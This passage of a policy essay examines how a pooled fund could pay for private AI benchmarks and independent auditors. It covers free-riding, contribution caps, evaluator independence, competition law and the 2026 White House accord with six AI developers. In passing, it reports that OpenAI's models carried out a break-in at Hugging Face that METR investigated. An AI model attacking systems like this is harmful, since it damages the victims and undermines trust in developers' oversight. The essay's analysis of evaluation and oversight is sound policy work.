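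Only the builder, the evaluators running the test and an outside auditor should see the live items. Contributors should see them when everyone else does, after the fund has retired them. NIST, the US standards agency, already runs a similar programme on a small scale. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), it tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its three initial tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. A pooled fund could ask contributors to install their models in such an environment. Otherwise every question goes to the developer's own servers, and the fund has to treat it as exposed.

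A fund has to budget for replacing its benchmarks from the start. On the earlier estimates, a benchmark that costs $1 million to build and lasts eight months costs about $217,000 a month, including regular runs of one expensive model. Keeping one going for a year, with replacements, would cost $2.6 million. The smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's range, $9.5 million, could sustain three for a year. The same money could build nine new benchmarks, but that would leave only $500,000 to run them, and the runs would cost almost $10 million a year.

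The budget also has to cover model use, or evaluators will depend on free credits from the companies they test. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using credits that OpenAI paid for, although OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens. One $9.5 million contribution would pay for 23 inquiries of that size.

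### Companies that don't pay

When fees are voluntary, each developer has an incentive to let the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if every developer pays can reduce this problem. In the earlier example of six developers and a $2 million benchmark, a developer that refused to pay would lose its own net gain of about $167,000, because nobody would build the benchmark.

If every developer must sign the contract, one that expects a bad score can block the project. Requiring only five signatures removes this veto, but each developer would then prefer to let the others sign and pay. Requiring five is probably still better, because a benchmark with one free-rider is more useful than no benchmark.

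Governments can also reward companies for joining. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which governments set safety standards and licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in get a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom advocates this model, so its claim that major players are converging on it deserves some caution. But Stan reports that California passed a bill in 2026, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. If certification requires results from a pooled fund's benchmarks, a developer that wants the legal benefit has to help pay for them.

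Another flaw of opt-in audits is that companies with something to hide can stay out. Benchmarks are less vulnerable to this because an evaluator can buy ordinary access to any model on the market and publish its score, whether or not the developer contributes. The fund should do this from the start and list next to each score whether the developer paid. Developers that don't contribute could still refuse to have unreleased models tested, and only a law or a condition of sale would change that.

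### Companies that pay the most

A levy proportional to spending makes the fund depend on its largest contributors. If one company spends $100 billion and four others spend $19 billion each, the large company would pay $50 million of an $88 million total, or 57%. The fund would have to lay off evaluators if that company left, which would give the company influence over the fund even without a board seat.

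The fund could limit any contributor to a quarter of the total. In this example, the limit would reduce the large company's payment to about $12.7 million and the fund to $50.7 million, a loss of $37 million a year. Three-year commitments, with each year's money paid in advance, would avoid that loss and still give evaluators time to replace a contributor that left. The limit is safer than these commitments if the fund can operate on the smaller amount, as a benchmark fund probably could.

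The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

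If a benchmark fund applied the same conditions strictly, it would have few evaluators to choose from. Arena and Epoch AI, for example, have developers as clients. The fund could require an evaluator to give up such business, but it would have to offer enough steady work to replace the income. A more practical rule for the first few years would bar an evaluator from testing its own clients' models but allow it to build benchmarks or test other companies' models.

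The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A pooled fund would have this effect if developers could cite its approval while steering the fund away from the harms that matter most. The topic panel therefore needs members who represent people affected by AI, as well as technical experts and buyers.

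### Competition law and slow committees

A pooled fund brings rivals together to discuss their products, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on or tell each other. Koivula and Tlaie expect an independent non-profit administrator to reduce the risk of breaking that law. The administrator should collect the money separately from each company and never pass one company's unreleased results to another. New developers should be able to join on the same terms, so that established ones can't use the fund to keep them out.

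If a company is known to pay exactly 0.05% of its AI spending, publishing its contribution lets rivals multiply the amount by 2,000 and learn its investment plans. Readers still need to know who paid, so the fund could name contributors and give rough ranges immediately, then publish exact amounts after the companies have released their annual accounts.

Committees can also waste much of a benchmark's useful life. If a committee spent four months choosing the evaluator and approving the contract, the earlier $1 million benchmark with eight useful months would have only four left. Its construction cost per useful month would double to $250,000.

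The fund can avoid most of that delay by keeping a list of approved evaluators with contracts already in place. The panel would choose topics once or twice a year and let the builder, who can test early items on the latest models, set the difficulty. Evaluators should also be able to correct faulty items without waiting for a vote.

### What exists now

The closest existing arrangement is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The fund combines company and philanthropic money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it to pay for assessments, and they cite its first administrator, the independent Meridian Institute, as a precedent for keeping contributors out of decisions. But that was only the initial arrangement, so a benchmark fund should make its administrator's independence a permanent rule that contributors can't change on their own.

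The White House accord of September 2026 takes the opposite approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

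On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company must set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). There is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

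| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Is taking part compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool of research money | Yes, the law required audits |
| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Developers, through a levy, and philanthropies | The proposal doesn't specify |
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | No |
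| White House accord | Each company | Each company | No |

The accord lets each company choose its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. AI auditors may not falsify results, though, because a well-known auditor has a reputation to lose, while the Gujarat market had dozens of small firms competing on price. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in concentrated markets but point out that it hasn't kept American financial reporting reliably accurate without regulatory oversight.

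Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if the accord required accredited firms. The question is still a good one, and the answer from Gujarat is that someone other than the company should assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their work. The six companies could make both changes when their first contracts end, by paying the same fees to a shared administrator.

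The accord's auditors will also need tests to run. If each auditor chooses or builds its own, nobody will be able to compare the six companies' results, and the companies will pay for similar work six times. A pooled fund could give all six auditors the same private benchmarks, even if each company still hired its own auditor.
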